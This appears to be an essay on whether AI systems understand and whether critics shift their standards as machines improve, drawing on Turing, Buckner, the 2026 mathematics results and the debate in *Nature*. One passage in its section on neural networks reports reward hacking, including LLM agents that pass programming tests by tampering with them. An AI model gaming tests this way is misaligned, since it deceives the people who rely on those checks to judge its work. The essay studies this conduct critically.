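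IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 but lost the match. It won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue played only chess, and it worked mainly by search. It tried each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, and scored the resulting positions with a formula based on factors such as the pieces left and the safety of the king. It then chose the move that led to the best position it could force. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means examining 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. The 1997 machine examined roughly 200 million a second and would have needed about nine seconds. By skipping lines of play that couldn't affect its choice, it could look much further ahead in the same time.

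After the 1996 match, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said it was possible to play chess without deep thinking, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings. Aeroplanes do fly, so the comparison implies that the computer really plays chess, and Hofstadter withdrew only the claim that playing it well takes thought.

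Hofstadter had treated winning at chess as a sufficient sign of general intelligence, so he did move the standard, and did so openly. The flaw he found was that chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so enough calculation can take the place of judgement. He could have seen this in 1979, since Shannon had described in 1950 how a machine could play by search. He went on to regard abilities such as making analogies and holding a conversation as signs of thought. Nearly everybody has these abilities, and nobody had taken most people's inability to beat the world champion as a sign that they couldn't think. The revision looks principled, though it would have been more impressive if he had made it before a computer won a game against the champion.

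Whether Deep Blue understood chess is a separate question, and a difficult one for accounts that treat understanding as an ability. If someone had asked what would change with a bishop on a different square, Deep Blue could have searched the new position and given a better answer than almost any human player.

LLMs later reached some of the abilities that Hofstadter had fallen back on. In a video interview in the summer of 2023, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that the experience was traumatic. He expected AI to eclipse humans soon, and said he thought about this every day and found it depressing. That same summer he also wrote scornfully in *The Atlantic* about GPT-4's attempt to imitate his prose. He plainly wished the machines had failed and could have proposed yet another test, but for the most part he conceded. This is only one case, but it shows that someone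 can accept a conclusion they hate.

### The Turing test

Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average questioner in his test would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People have often treated this forecast as a pass mark.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the test in 2025. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then decided which was the person. When the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they identified the real person only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%.

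The score depended heavily on the instructions. Jones and Bergen had told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, judges picked it as the human 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. GPT-4.5 presumably understood English equally well with and without the persona, so the difference must mostly reflect what people expect a stranger online to sound like. Judges also took most of the human participants for machines when the alternative was GPT-4.5 with the persona, and nobody concluded that those people didn't understand the conversation.

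Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe the Turing test as a benchmark that is easy to game. They point to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that in 2014 persuaded a third of the judges at one event that it was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. In their view, such programs exploit shallow conversational cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges.

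Whether this criticism is a retreat depends on who makes it. Turing was willing to credit a machine with thought if it passed his test. Searle and Block rejected that inference in 1980 and 1981. A philosopher who repeats their objections today is keeping to an existing position, but someone who accepted the test until a machine passed it has changed their standard and should explain why. One good explanation is that a short chat with an untrained judge measures how human someone seems.

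The replacement standards vary more in how many people could meet them. Most people could pass a long oral examination by a skilled questioner on a subject they know well, but most could not make an original scientific discovery, so nobody should require one as proof of understanding. Checking whether most humans qualify only rules out standards that are too high, however. Every human would meet a requirement to have a human brain, but it would still be arbitrary unless someone explained why understanding needs one.

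### Mathematics in 2026

For most of the history of AI, few people expected machines to do research mathematics. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) recalls that the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program, proved dozens of theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, but only by working through known logic. As late as 2024, the Fields Medallist Terence Tao compared using a chatbot to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student".

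That changed within months in 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, in May an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in mathematics.

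Three days later, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that LLMs can solve major problems in many fields. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They write that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, and that other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. A company that mass-produces solutions can skip all of this. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

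Mathematicians held this view before September. William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that the measure of success in mathematics is whether it helps people think more clearly about the subject. In July, before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Understanding AI interviewed about 20 mathematicians, and many said that solving open problems was only one of their aims.

But mathematicians have not always acted on the view that understanding matters most. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees with that view but points out that universities have always rewarded producing papers. He finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. With the phrase "a certain sign of new insights", the medallists also come close to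 treating a solution as sufficient evidence of insight.

Some mathematicians never shared the medallists' priorities. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum that Gowers first set out a quarter of a century ago. It runs from people who value understanding as a means of solving problems to people who value problems as a means of gaining understanding. He worries that the declaration treats one temperament as the right one. For a mathematician at the problem-solving end, a machine's solution achieves the main goal, and the medallists' standard is a new one.

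Human proofs can also have the flaw the medallists describe. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid. Other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully, so it has had much less influence than such a result should. Cohn thinks an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all", whoever wrote it.

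### Whose understanding?

The medallists and Cohn are asking whether people understand the proofs, and the answer may be different for the machine. If Cohn's assumption is right, Mochizuki understands his proof and his readers don't. Readers can also learn a great deal from a textbook, which understands nothing. So if an AI proof baffles mathematicians, that is weak evidence that the AI failed to understand it.

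Cohn's description of the proofs is more informative. He says current models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions, and often produce messy arguments with elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications, though these may contain new and important ideas. If understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, an argument full of unnecessary steps suggests that its author hasn't seen which steps matter. But Cohn adds that human work often goes through the same stage before its authors tidy it up, so the mess might mean only that nobody trained the model to tidy its proofs. A better test would be to ask the model which assumptions the proof doesn't need, and what would fail if one of the others were false.

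It is also unclear what counts as the system in the Navier–Stokes case. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*. That is about 100 years of continuous work, and no single agent had to grasp the whole argument. Human mathematics has similar cases. In his response in Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind cites the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Anyone who says the mathematical community understands that proof needs a reason to deny that a group of agents could understand one in the same way.

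Where the ideas came from also matters. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that he and Levent Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having access to their work. If the model had copied their approach, its proof would be just as valid but weaker evidence of its own insight.

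Disputes about credit don't settle whether the machine understands. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI in mathematics that lists more than 4,400 signatories, reserves credit for humans. *Quanta Magazine* reported in November 2026, in "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?", that OpenAI signs papers as a company while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. OpenAI can sign a paper without anyone supposing that a company understands mathematics. Authors also answer for errors, so a person could deny Claude authorship while thinking that it understood every line. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who endorsed the Leiden Declaration, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. On that view, even a machine's perfect understanding would not achieve the goal.

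STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee says in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee is using behaviour as evidence of understanding, which is reasonable with people. But an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and viewers can't ask follow-up questions. Stronger oral defences would be harder to fake, and Tao and others want them too, according to Bumiller in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*.

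Most humans could not produce or explain a proof that gives mathematicians new insight. This doesn't undermine the medallists' standard as an account of what good mathematics is for. But if someone used that standard to argue that AI doesn't understand mathematics, the same argument would imply that almost nobody does.

The change also came when many mathematicians had a lot to lose. Three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in the autumn of 2026. About 70% said their chances of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, and 9% said they had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. Aaj Tak reports that 76.5% felt less desire to work on hard problems, and about as many would not be happy if AI solved a problem they had spent months or years on.

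Cohn, by contrast, describes trying for years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved, and calls her solution a clear gain for everyone, including him. The young mathematicians may expect less insight from an AI solution than Cohn got from hers, which would fit the declaration. They may also want to solve the problem themselves, or fear for their jobs. Their reported answers don't show which of these explanations apply, but do suggest that they take AI's abilities seriously, since a machine that couldn't do mathematics would hardly threaten their careers.

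### The argument in *Nature*

The most prominent recent accusation that people change the standard when machines meet it came before most of these events. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) argued that current LLMs have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Their subject is intelligence, which is broader than understanding one particular thing, but they treat the evidence for both in the same way. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that we infer other people's understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.

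They arrange the evidence in three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what the Turing test measures. The next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which they don't require because few humans make them. Johnson reports that they judged the best LLMs to have already reached the first two tiers.

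The reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence together. Suppose a student talks sensibly, wins olympiad medals and solves hard problems in chemistry and law. Someone could explain each success by a separate trick, but that explanation becomes less likely as the successes become more varied. A flaw in one test then matters less. For example, the persona that helped GPT-4.5 seem human would not have helped it solve an equation. However, the tests are not fully independent. If an LLM's training data included questions similar to those in every test, that overlap could inflate all the scores.

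Chen, Belkin and colleagues complain that the rival hypothesis, that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data, is revised after each success so that it always predicts failure just beyond what the machines can do. They are right that such a hypothesis explains very little. Their complaint is fair to anyone who predicted that text alone would never produce sensible advice about bears and then moved to a harder question when it did, but not to someone who said from the beginning that good answers would not be enough to show understanding.

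In an exchange among philosophers in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one commenter held that LLMs only interpolate, filling in cases between their training examples, and never extrapolate beyond them. He also thought that most of what humans do, even in science, is interpolation. If so, a new standard that requires extrapolation excludes most human thought.

Another commenter replied that the distinction is hard to apply to LLMs at all, because when an input has a great many dimensions, almost any new case lies outside the examples in some respect. If a new case has a 99% chance of falling within the range of the training examples on each of 1,000 independent measurements, its chance of doing so on all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

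### The replies

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also published a short reply in *Nature*, in turn accuse Chen, Belkin and colleagues of reaching their conclusion by redefining artificial general intelligence (AGI). Earlier definitions required flexible competence in a wide range of environments, but in their view high benchmark scores are enough to meet the new one. The definition also has financial consequences. Scientific American reports that, under an agreement Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

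The standard of broad competence is older than LLMs, so its proponents did not adopt it in response to LLMs, and they can explain the flaw in benchmarks without mentioning them. For example, in a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could do it with new pictures, but nobody credited the pigeons with flexible reasoning for this. Most humans have broad competence, though not perfect reliability.

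Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity depends on how firms use AI as well as on how intelligent it is. They also attribute AI's solutions to some of Erdős's problems to a rapid search through existing techniques, and say that LLMs struggle with long chains of reasoning. The results of the following months make both claims much harder to defend. A sceptic who explained the Navier–Stokes solution as mere recombination, without saying what result would count as more than that, would be retreating in the way the *Nature* commentary describes.

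Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, found a shift within the commentary itself. It begins by informally defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It later calls the objection that some of those tasks require a body anthropocentric. But its own definition is based on humans, so it is hard to fault critics for taking that definition literally. The commentary also answers the objection with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His example shows that someone can be intelligent without much movement, but he had learned about the world with a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* reaches a milder conclusion, that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities and AI may have it in one sense but not in another.

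Vannacci (2026) argues in another *Nature* reply, *AI and the human mind*, that humans and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. We credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of their behaviour. With LLMs we have one, the statistical prediction of text, so we don't need to suppose that they understand. Establishing AGI would take behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

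This requirement seems impossible to meet. Every machine's behaviour has a mechanical explanation, and presumably every brain's does too. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how the brain works. "Prediction" also describes what engineers trained the network to do, not how it does it. The network that learned clock arithmetic predicted answers both before and after it found a general method.

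The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a better objection, also at Daily Nous. He argues that holding a machine to a different standard of evidence is not bias. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that something is a fruit. If we knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Likewise, an inference to the best explanation should take into account that engineers built LLMs to produce humanlike text.

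Maudlin has not moved the standard either, since he relies on the old example of an enormous look-up table. He is also right that background knowledge matters, but it can only weaken an inference from behaviour, and more varied behaviour can strengthen that inference again. Another commenter asked him whether any performance could persuade him that a system very unlike a human was intelligent. Maudlin answered that the output alone could not. He wants evidence that the system works in a way appropriately similar to ours, but admits that we don't yet know how we do it. Until someone says which similarities matter, researchers can't use his standard to test a machine, even if they can record its every activation.

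## The argument that human self-regard distorts the judgement

Turing suspected that people resist the idea of thinking machines partly for reasons unrelated to evidence. In 1950 he answered the "heads in the sand" objection, which he treated as a hope that machines can't think, because the consequences would be too dreadful. He wrote that people seldom say this so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the question. People like to believe that humans are somehow superior to the rest of creation, and preferably that they are necessarily superior, since then they could never lose their commanding position. He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectual people, who value the power of thinking more than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

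Turing's only evidence for this was his own impression of people. He added that those who held this objection would probably not be interested in any criteria for thinking. That suggests a way to spot them, since someone whose doubts rest on evidence should be able to say what evidence would remove them. But this sign is unreliable. Fenoglio says that no behaviour could show that an LLM takes part in a language game, and the reasons given don't depend on human superiority.

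Turing also described a more innocent source of doubt, which is limited experience. People have seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and useless outside one narrow purpose, and they conclude that machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Vanity can produce the same denial. Meeting better machines ought to change the mind of someone who generalised from bad ones, but someone protecting human status has more to protect as machines improve.

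### Chimpanzees behind Plexiglas

Cameron Buckner's idea of anthropofabulation explains how a flattering view of humans could unintentionally enter scientific standards. He coined the word for a dispute about animals. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, he defines it as an error with two parts. One is semantic anthropocentrism, which means defining a vague psychological term by the human level of ability. The other is an exaggerated idea of what humans usually do. Using the actual human level as a standard is sometimes defensible, but most human thought would fail a standard based on the exaggerated level.

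His main example is theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others see, want and believe. Researchers broadly agree that chimpanzees respond well to what another animal can see when competing with it, but mostly fail to when they have to cooperate. Michael Tomasello and his colleagues count the success in competition as a form of theory of mind. Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues call it mere "behaviour-reading", because they think a real theory of mind has to work across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people seldom use this general ability in everyday life, and has even written that adults approach social situations "in more chimp-like ways than young children". The two camps could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

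The demand for reliability can also be misplaced. A low-ranking chimpanzee that overlooks a dominant animal's anger may die, whereas one that runs away needlessly loses very little. It therefore does best to run at the slightest sign of anger, even though it will often be wrong. An observer who counted its mistakes might conclude that it was bad at recognising anger, when it was running at doubtful signs because missing real anger is more dangerous.

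An inflated view of human ability can also make unfair experiments look fair. Buckner draws on a review by the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who found that studies comparing apes with children rarely tested them under the same conditions. The children dealt with their own species, knew the materials and often had a parent nearby, while the chimpanzees dealt with humans and had no parent present. In some studies the child sat on a familiar adult's lap and the chimpanzee faced strangers through Plexiglas. Someone who thinks that human social understanding works equally well everywhere won't expect a familiar adult's presence to affect the child's performance. Testers made a similar mistake when they gave people, but not language models, practice on nested sentences.

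Comparative psychologists already had a rule, known as Morgan's Canon after C. Lloyd Morgan, that they should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Buckner pairs it with a rule he takes from David Hume, that any explanation of a mental operation shared by humans and animals should apply to both. Hume complained that philosophers credited people with a refinement of thought beyond the reach of "children and the common people in our own species". In practice, researchers following Hume's rule should be as sceptical about human performance as about animal performance.

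Buckner agrees with a reply Povinelli could make, that what makes humans unusual is worth studying, but he objects to treating the unusual ability as the only genuine one. He proposes comparing definitions by how many cases they cover and how much we can learn from them about each case. A definition that only exceptional human performance satisfies clearly separates people from chimpanzees, but it explains little of what either does most of the time. He also admits that anthropofabulous reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer.

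The same dispute has since arisen over LLMs. In one standard test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what she thinks is inside. Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5 often failed to take account of the change, and he concluded that LLMs probably had no theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann report a later study by Pi and colleagues, who found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the change implied, for example that the person could see the contents. The model may have had more trouble working out that people can see into a transparent bag than reasoning about their beliefs. Applying the same scepticism to people would mean giving them the altered stories too, and asking how much their success depends on experience with transparent bags.

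### Four complaints about neural networks

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, applied the idea to deep neural networks. Critics said that these networks needed too much data, that trick images fooled them, that nobody could explain their behaviour, and that they exploited loopholes instead of solving problems. Buckner replied to each criticism that much the same is true of people. If he is right, and people nevertheless understand things, these criticisms can't show that the networks don't.

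Neural networks seem to need far more training examples than people do. A standard collection for training networks to label pictures contains 14 million images. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human examples. We would ordinarily count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example, but human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so the infant gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy from different angles. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming. If it replayed these views only five times, the total would pass 30,000. Buckner himself estimates "tens of thousands".

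Thousands of views of one toy are much less informative than as many pictures of different toys, so counting views overstates how much information the infant receives. The argument from counting views is also weaker for language. Whether a person or an LLM has had more data depends on whether we count words or images. Suppose that someone hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years, or about 219 million words. An LLM trained on ten trillion words has had about 46,000 times as many. But at ten images a second for 16 hours a day, the same person has had more than four billion views of the world, while a text-only LLM has had none.

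Another part of the reply holds up better today. Critics contrasted networks with people who can copy an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once. When networks did learn as quickly, critics dismissed the result because the networks had so much prior training. But people can do this only after years of reading and writing. Today's LLMs often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, and it would be inconsistent to dismiss this because of their earlier training while ignoring people's. How much data a system needed also has little to do with whether it now understands, just as a student who took three years to grasp calculus may grasp it as well as one who took three months.

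Researchers slightly altered a photograph that a network had classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. People couldn't see the difference, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Networks also confidently labelled other images that looked like meaningless patterns to people. When Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns with a list of possible labels, the participants guessed the network's choice with high accuracy. Buckner points out that the networks had to choose from a list and couldn't reject an image. An inkblot can look like a duck without anyone thinking it is one, and perhaps the networks' labels reflected only that sort of resemblance.

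This is a good defence for the meaningless patterns, but not for the panda, which nobody would say looked like a gibbon. For cases like that, Buckner relies on work by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks only on trick images and found that they then did well on ordinary ones. When they removed the features that the tricks exploit from the training images, the networks got worse. The features are therefore real regularities, which people may be unable to see. That is a reason not to call the network's method a fraud, but the network was still wrong about the panda, because a regularity that usually works had misled it, as clue words misled BERT.

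Current chatbots can say that a question makes no sense, so Buckner's point about forced choices rarely excuses them in conversation. It still applies to multiple-choice tests, where a model has to pick an answer even when every option is bad.

**Opacity.** Critics called networks black boxes because nobody could tell from their billions of numbers why they made a decision. Buckner answers that people know their own reasons much less well than they think. In some patients, surgeons have cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter shows only the right half an instruction to get up and walk, the patient walks. Asked why, the patient answers with the left half, which does most of the talking and never saw the instruction. A typical answer is that he wanted to get a Coke from the kitchen. Similarly, when experimenters secretly swap the option a person with an intact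 brain chose for another, most people readily explain why they preferred the one they never picked.

We may prefer explanations that sound human to ones that are closer to the real cause. Ehsan and colleagues built a system that played the video game Frogger and justified its moves with phrases it had learned from human players. The phrases had no direct link to what caused the moves, but people liked them better than the numbers that came closest to the real cause.

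This rebuttal applies to LLMs, which can explain their answers fluently in words that don't match the process behind them. The mismatch is a reason to distrust the explanation, but it doesn't show that the model failed to understand the question. By the same reasoning, nobody who took part in the swapping experiment understood the question they were asked. Buckner accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. But networks are now easier to inspect than brains, so being a "black box" no longer clearly counts against them in a comparison with people.

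**Loopholes.** Reinforcement learning trains a network with a score for success, and networks often find unintended ways to raise it. One network playing a boat-racing game drove in tight circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race. Buckner compares it with players of the game Fallout 4 who spent twelve hours straight building and dismantling tens of thousands of copper statues because each one earned a little experience. People don't conclude that these players misunderstood the game. He adds that universities and companies chase rankings and other numerical targets in much the same way.

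The comparison matters for LLM agents, which sometimes pass a programming test by tampering with it. But Buckner's reply doesn't address a difference between the boat and the statue-builders. The players know that making statues isn't the point of the game and would say so if asked, whereas the boat network's behaviour gave no sign that it had any notion of a race apart from the score. We can ask an LLM what the user wanted. If it answers correctly and cheats anyway, the cheating is better evidence of what its training rewarded than of whether it understood the task.

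Buckner deliberately left out language, the ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways, and the ability to tell causes from correlations. Most of the debate about LLMs concerns these three topics. His rebuttals therefore remove several bad reasons for denying that AI systems understand, but they don't give a reason to think that they do, and he says he never aimed to give one.

Keller and Eisenmann give a similar reply to the complaint that an LLM can't be doing anything as sophisticated as thinking because its only goal is to predict the next word. Evolution's goals, survival and reproduction, are just as simple, they say, yet it led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This shows that a simple goal can produce complicated processing, but experiments like those on Othello are needed to find out whether it has done so in a particular model.

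### What a motive can discredit

Even if every sceptic were vain, their arguments might be sound. Turing addressed both the vanity and the argument when he answered another objection. Kurt Gödel had shown that any sufficiently powerful logical system is either inconsistent or contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and related results imply that every computer will fail on some question. Some people took this to show that human minds are superior. Turing noted that catching a machine out gives us "a certain feeling of superiority", but he also replied that nobody had proved humans to be free of such limits, and that someone who outwits one machine hasn't outwitted all of them. Neither reply depends on his opponents being vain.

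The "heads in the sand" objection is different because it consists only of a motive. A conclusion is not false just because it would be dreadful, which may be why Turing offered only consolation, suggesting that it could perhaps be found in the transmigration of souls.

It is also easier to accuse someone of vanity than to show it. Searle accepted that apes and dogs have minds, and both he and Block were willing to say the same of Martians. These would be odd concessions if their main aim had been to keep humans special. One could reply that Martians are imaginary and threaten nobody, whereas computers might take our jobs. That may be true, but it is a guess about two philosophers' feelings and doesn't answer their arguments.

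Caution could also explain the same behaviour. After people believed that ELIZA understood them, researchers had good reason to be wary of their own impressions. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a 2023 editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* recommended editing human terms out of descriptions of AI. They also cite Melanie Mitchell's warning that picturing an LLM as a mind affects how people use it and what laws they make for it. Wrongly believing that a chatbot understands her symptoms may do a patient more harm than wrongly doubting it, which may lose her only some good advice.

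If wrongly assuming that a model understands would do more harm than wrongly assuming that it doesn't, that can justify acting as if it doesn't understand, but it isn't a reason to believe so. Similarly, the nervous chimpanzee's policy of running away isn't evidence that the dominant animal is angry. A hospital could have sound reasons for refusing to rely on a model without knowing whether it understands medicine.

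Sceptical researchers often say that a machine lacks the "genuine" or "real" form of a capacity, and Buckner takes such words as a warning sign. He cites Bringsjord and colleagues, who held that real learning requires being able to demonstrate what one has learned from formal definitions, as a mathematics student can. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk. The words also make it easy to raise the standard each time a machine meets it. But "genuine" sometimes marks a clear difference. Block could say that his table's conversation wasn't genuine because it retrieved every reply from storage. The word is suspect when nobody can say what difference it marks, or when the difference would exclude most people.

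### The charge of dehumanisation

Some critics think the real slight is describing machines in human terms, which belittles human beings. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest develops this argument in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), which defines AI as a relationship between people and tools in which a tool seems to take over some human mental work. By this definition, even an abacus can count as AI. She thinks that talk of intelligent machines hides the people who do the work, including the low-paid workers who refine chatbots' output. She compares such systems to the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine of the eighteenth century that had a person hidden inside.

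She also describes how women lost credit for their work to machines. "Computer" was once a job title, and many of those who held it were women. Katherine Johnson recalled that her superiors at NASA asked her to check a trajectory calculated by an electronic computer. Guest writes that historians later left such women out, and that the rise of electronic computers made this easier. She and her colleagues use the term "Pygmalion displacement" for a process that treats women as less than human and the technology as more human. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-invented the octopus thought experiment, also thinks that crediting machines with human qualities diminishes people.

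This is a serious point about who deserves credit and pay, but it has less bearing on whether a model understands anything. A student who learned chemistry from badly paid teachers still understands chemistry. The hidden workers would matter if they were writing a chatbot's replies as it ran, because the system being judged would include them. When a model answers a new question on its own, the workers are part of its history, as the teachers are part of the student's.

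Guest argues against the tests more directly. She says that using psychological experiments on a machine assumes that its standing is comparable to an organism's, which is the point in dispute. That is a fair reason not to interpret a machine's pass, such as GPT-4's on the bar exam, as we would a person's. But giving a test doesn't assume that the machine will pass. Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a test from child psychology and concluded that it lacked the ability being tested, and Liu and Ding reached much the same conclusion about Centaur after testing it with altered instructions.

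Guest also compares more automation to a longer road, saying that nothing magical happens however far we extend it. Yet the network that learned clock arithmetic changed its method during training, and no magic was involved. She says that biology and cognition are unlike roads in this respect, but brains also consist of simple parts, so that difference needs a separate argument.

Dehumanisation could also work in the opposite direction, with machines becoming the model for people. The psychologist and behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro (2026) calls this *LLMorphism*. He says people may notice that LLMs talk like humans and infer that humans think like LLMs. He considers the inference biased because similar words can come from very different processes. Experiments could test his prediction that people will reason this way. His argument is compatible with Buckner's advice to take a less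 flattering view of human thought, because Buckner relies on studies of people, whereas Capraro objects to learning about people from chatbots.

If he is right that people who credit machines with understanding come to think less of one another, that would be a strong reason to choose words carefully, and perhaps to avoid "understands" in advertisements. It would not make the statement "this model understands falling objects" false. As an argument about machines, his has the same weakness as the "heads in the sand" argument, although concern for underpaid workers is a better motive than wanting humans to be superior to the rest of creation.

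### When pride favours the machine

Human pride can also make people too generous to machines. Someone who has built an impressive system has reason to think well of it, and so do the company's investors. *Position* (2024), a paper about exaggerated claims of artificial general intelligence, applies a psychological theory that people see human traits in things partly because they want to feel competent. Thinking of a thing as having a familiar kind of mind helps them explain and predict what it will do. AI experts are under constant pressure to show competence, so the theory predicts that they too will be prone to anthropomorphism. The intellectual people in Turing's remark, who prize thinking most, may resent a machine that thinks, but they may also be proud to have made one.

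A company with a commercial motive can attribute a mental life to its product without believing it has one. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, describes "strategic pretence", in which a company implies that its product has a mental life to attract users, but is ready to withdraw the claim. His example is the companion chatbot Replika, which its makers have marketed as an "empathetic friend", although a help page states that it is not sentient. Peters is writing about consciousness, but "understands" is one of the words he lists, and it is easier to defend in an advertisement because its meaning is less definite.

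A high opinion of language can have the same effect even when no money is at stake. Descartes thought the ability to reply sensibly to anything was the only reliable outward sign of thought. People who take fluent speech as the mark of a mind are likely to see one in anything that speaks fluently. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly suggests that because we think language and intelligence make us special, we suppose that consciousness must come with them.

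Comparing chatbots with AlphaFold, which doesn't talk, illustrates the bias. AlphaFold predicts the shapes that proteins fold into, and has outperformed specialists who spent their careers on the problem. Yet people ask far less often whether it understands proteins than whether a chatbot understands a joke. If competence alone prompted the question, people would ask it as readily about AlphaFold as about chatbots.

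We probably tend to see minds where there are none. People who watched Heider and Simmel's animation of moving triangles and a circle described a story of pursuit, fear and escape. One evolutionary explanation is that failing to notice a predator can be fatal, while a false alarm does little harm. Freire and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with LLMs. This is some evidence that LLMs are different, but Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance might only make the illusion last longer.

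Each bias also has a typical bad argument. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), enthusiasts treat broad success and fluent style as proof of human-like understanding, while debunkers treat next-word prediction and the lack of a body as proof that the models lack it.

### Two judges

An invented example can show how much a judge's bias should matter. In 200 cases a machine seems to understand something, and in half of them it does. A careful judge denies understanding in 90% of the cases where it is absent and 20% of those where it is present. A motivated judge, who would rather that machines didn't understand, denies it in 95% and 70% respectively.

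The careful judge makes 90 + 20 = 110 denials, of which 90 are right. A denial from this judge therefore raises the probability that the machine doesn't understand from 50% to about 82%. The motivated judge makes 95 + 70 = 165 denials, of which 95 are right, so a denial raises the probability only to about 58%.

| Judge | Denies when understanding is absent | Denies when it is present | If the judge denies, chance of no understanding | If the judge credits, chance of understanding |
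|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 82% | 89% |
| Motivated | 95% | 70% | 58% | 86% |

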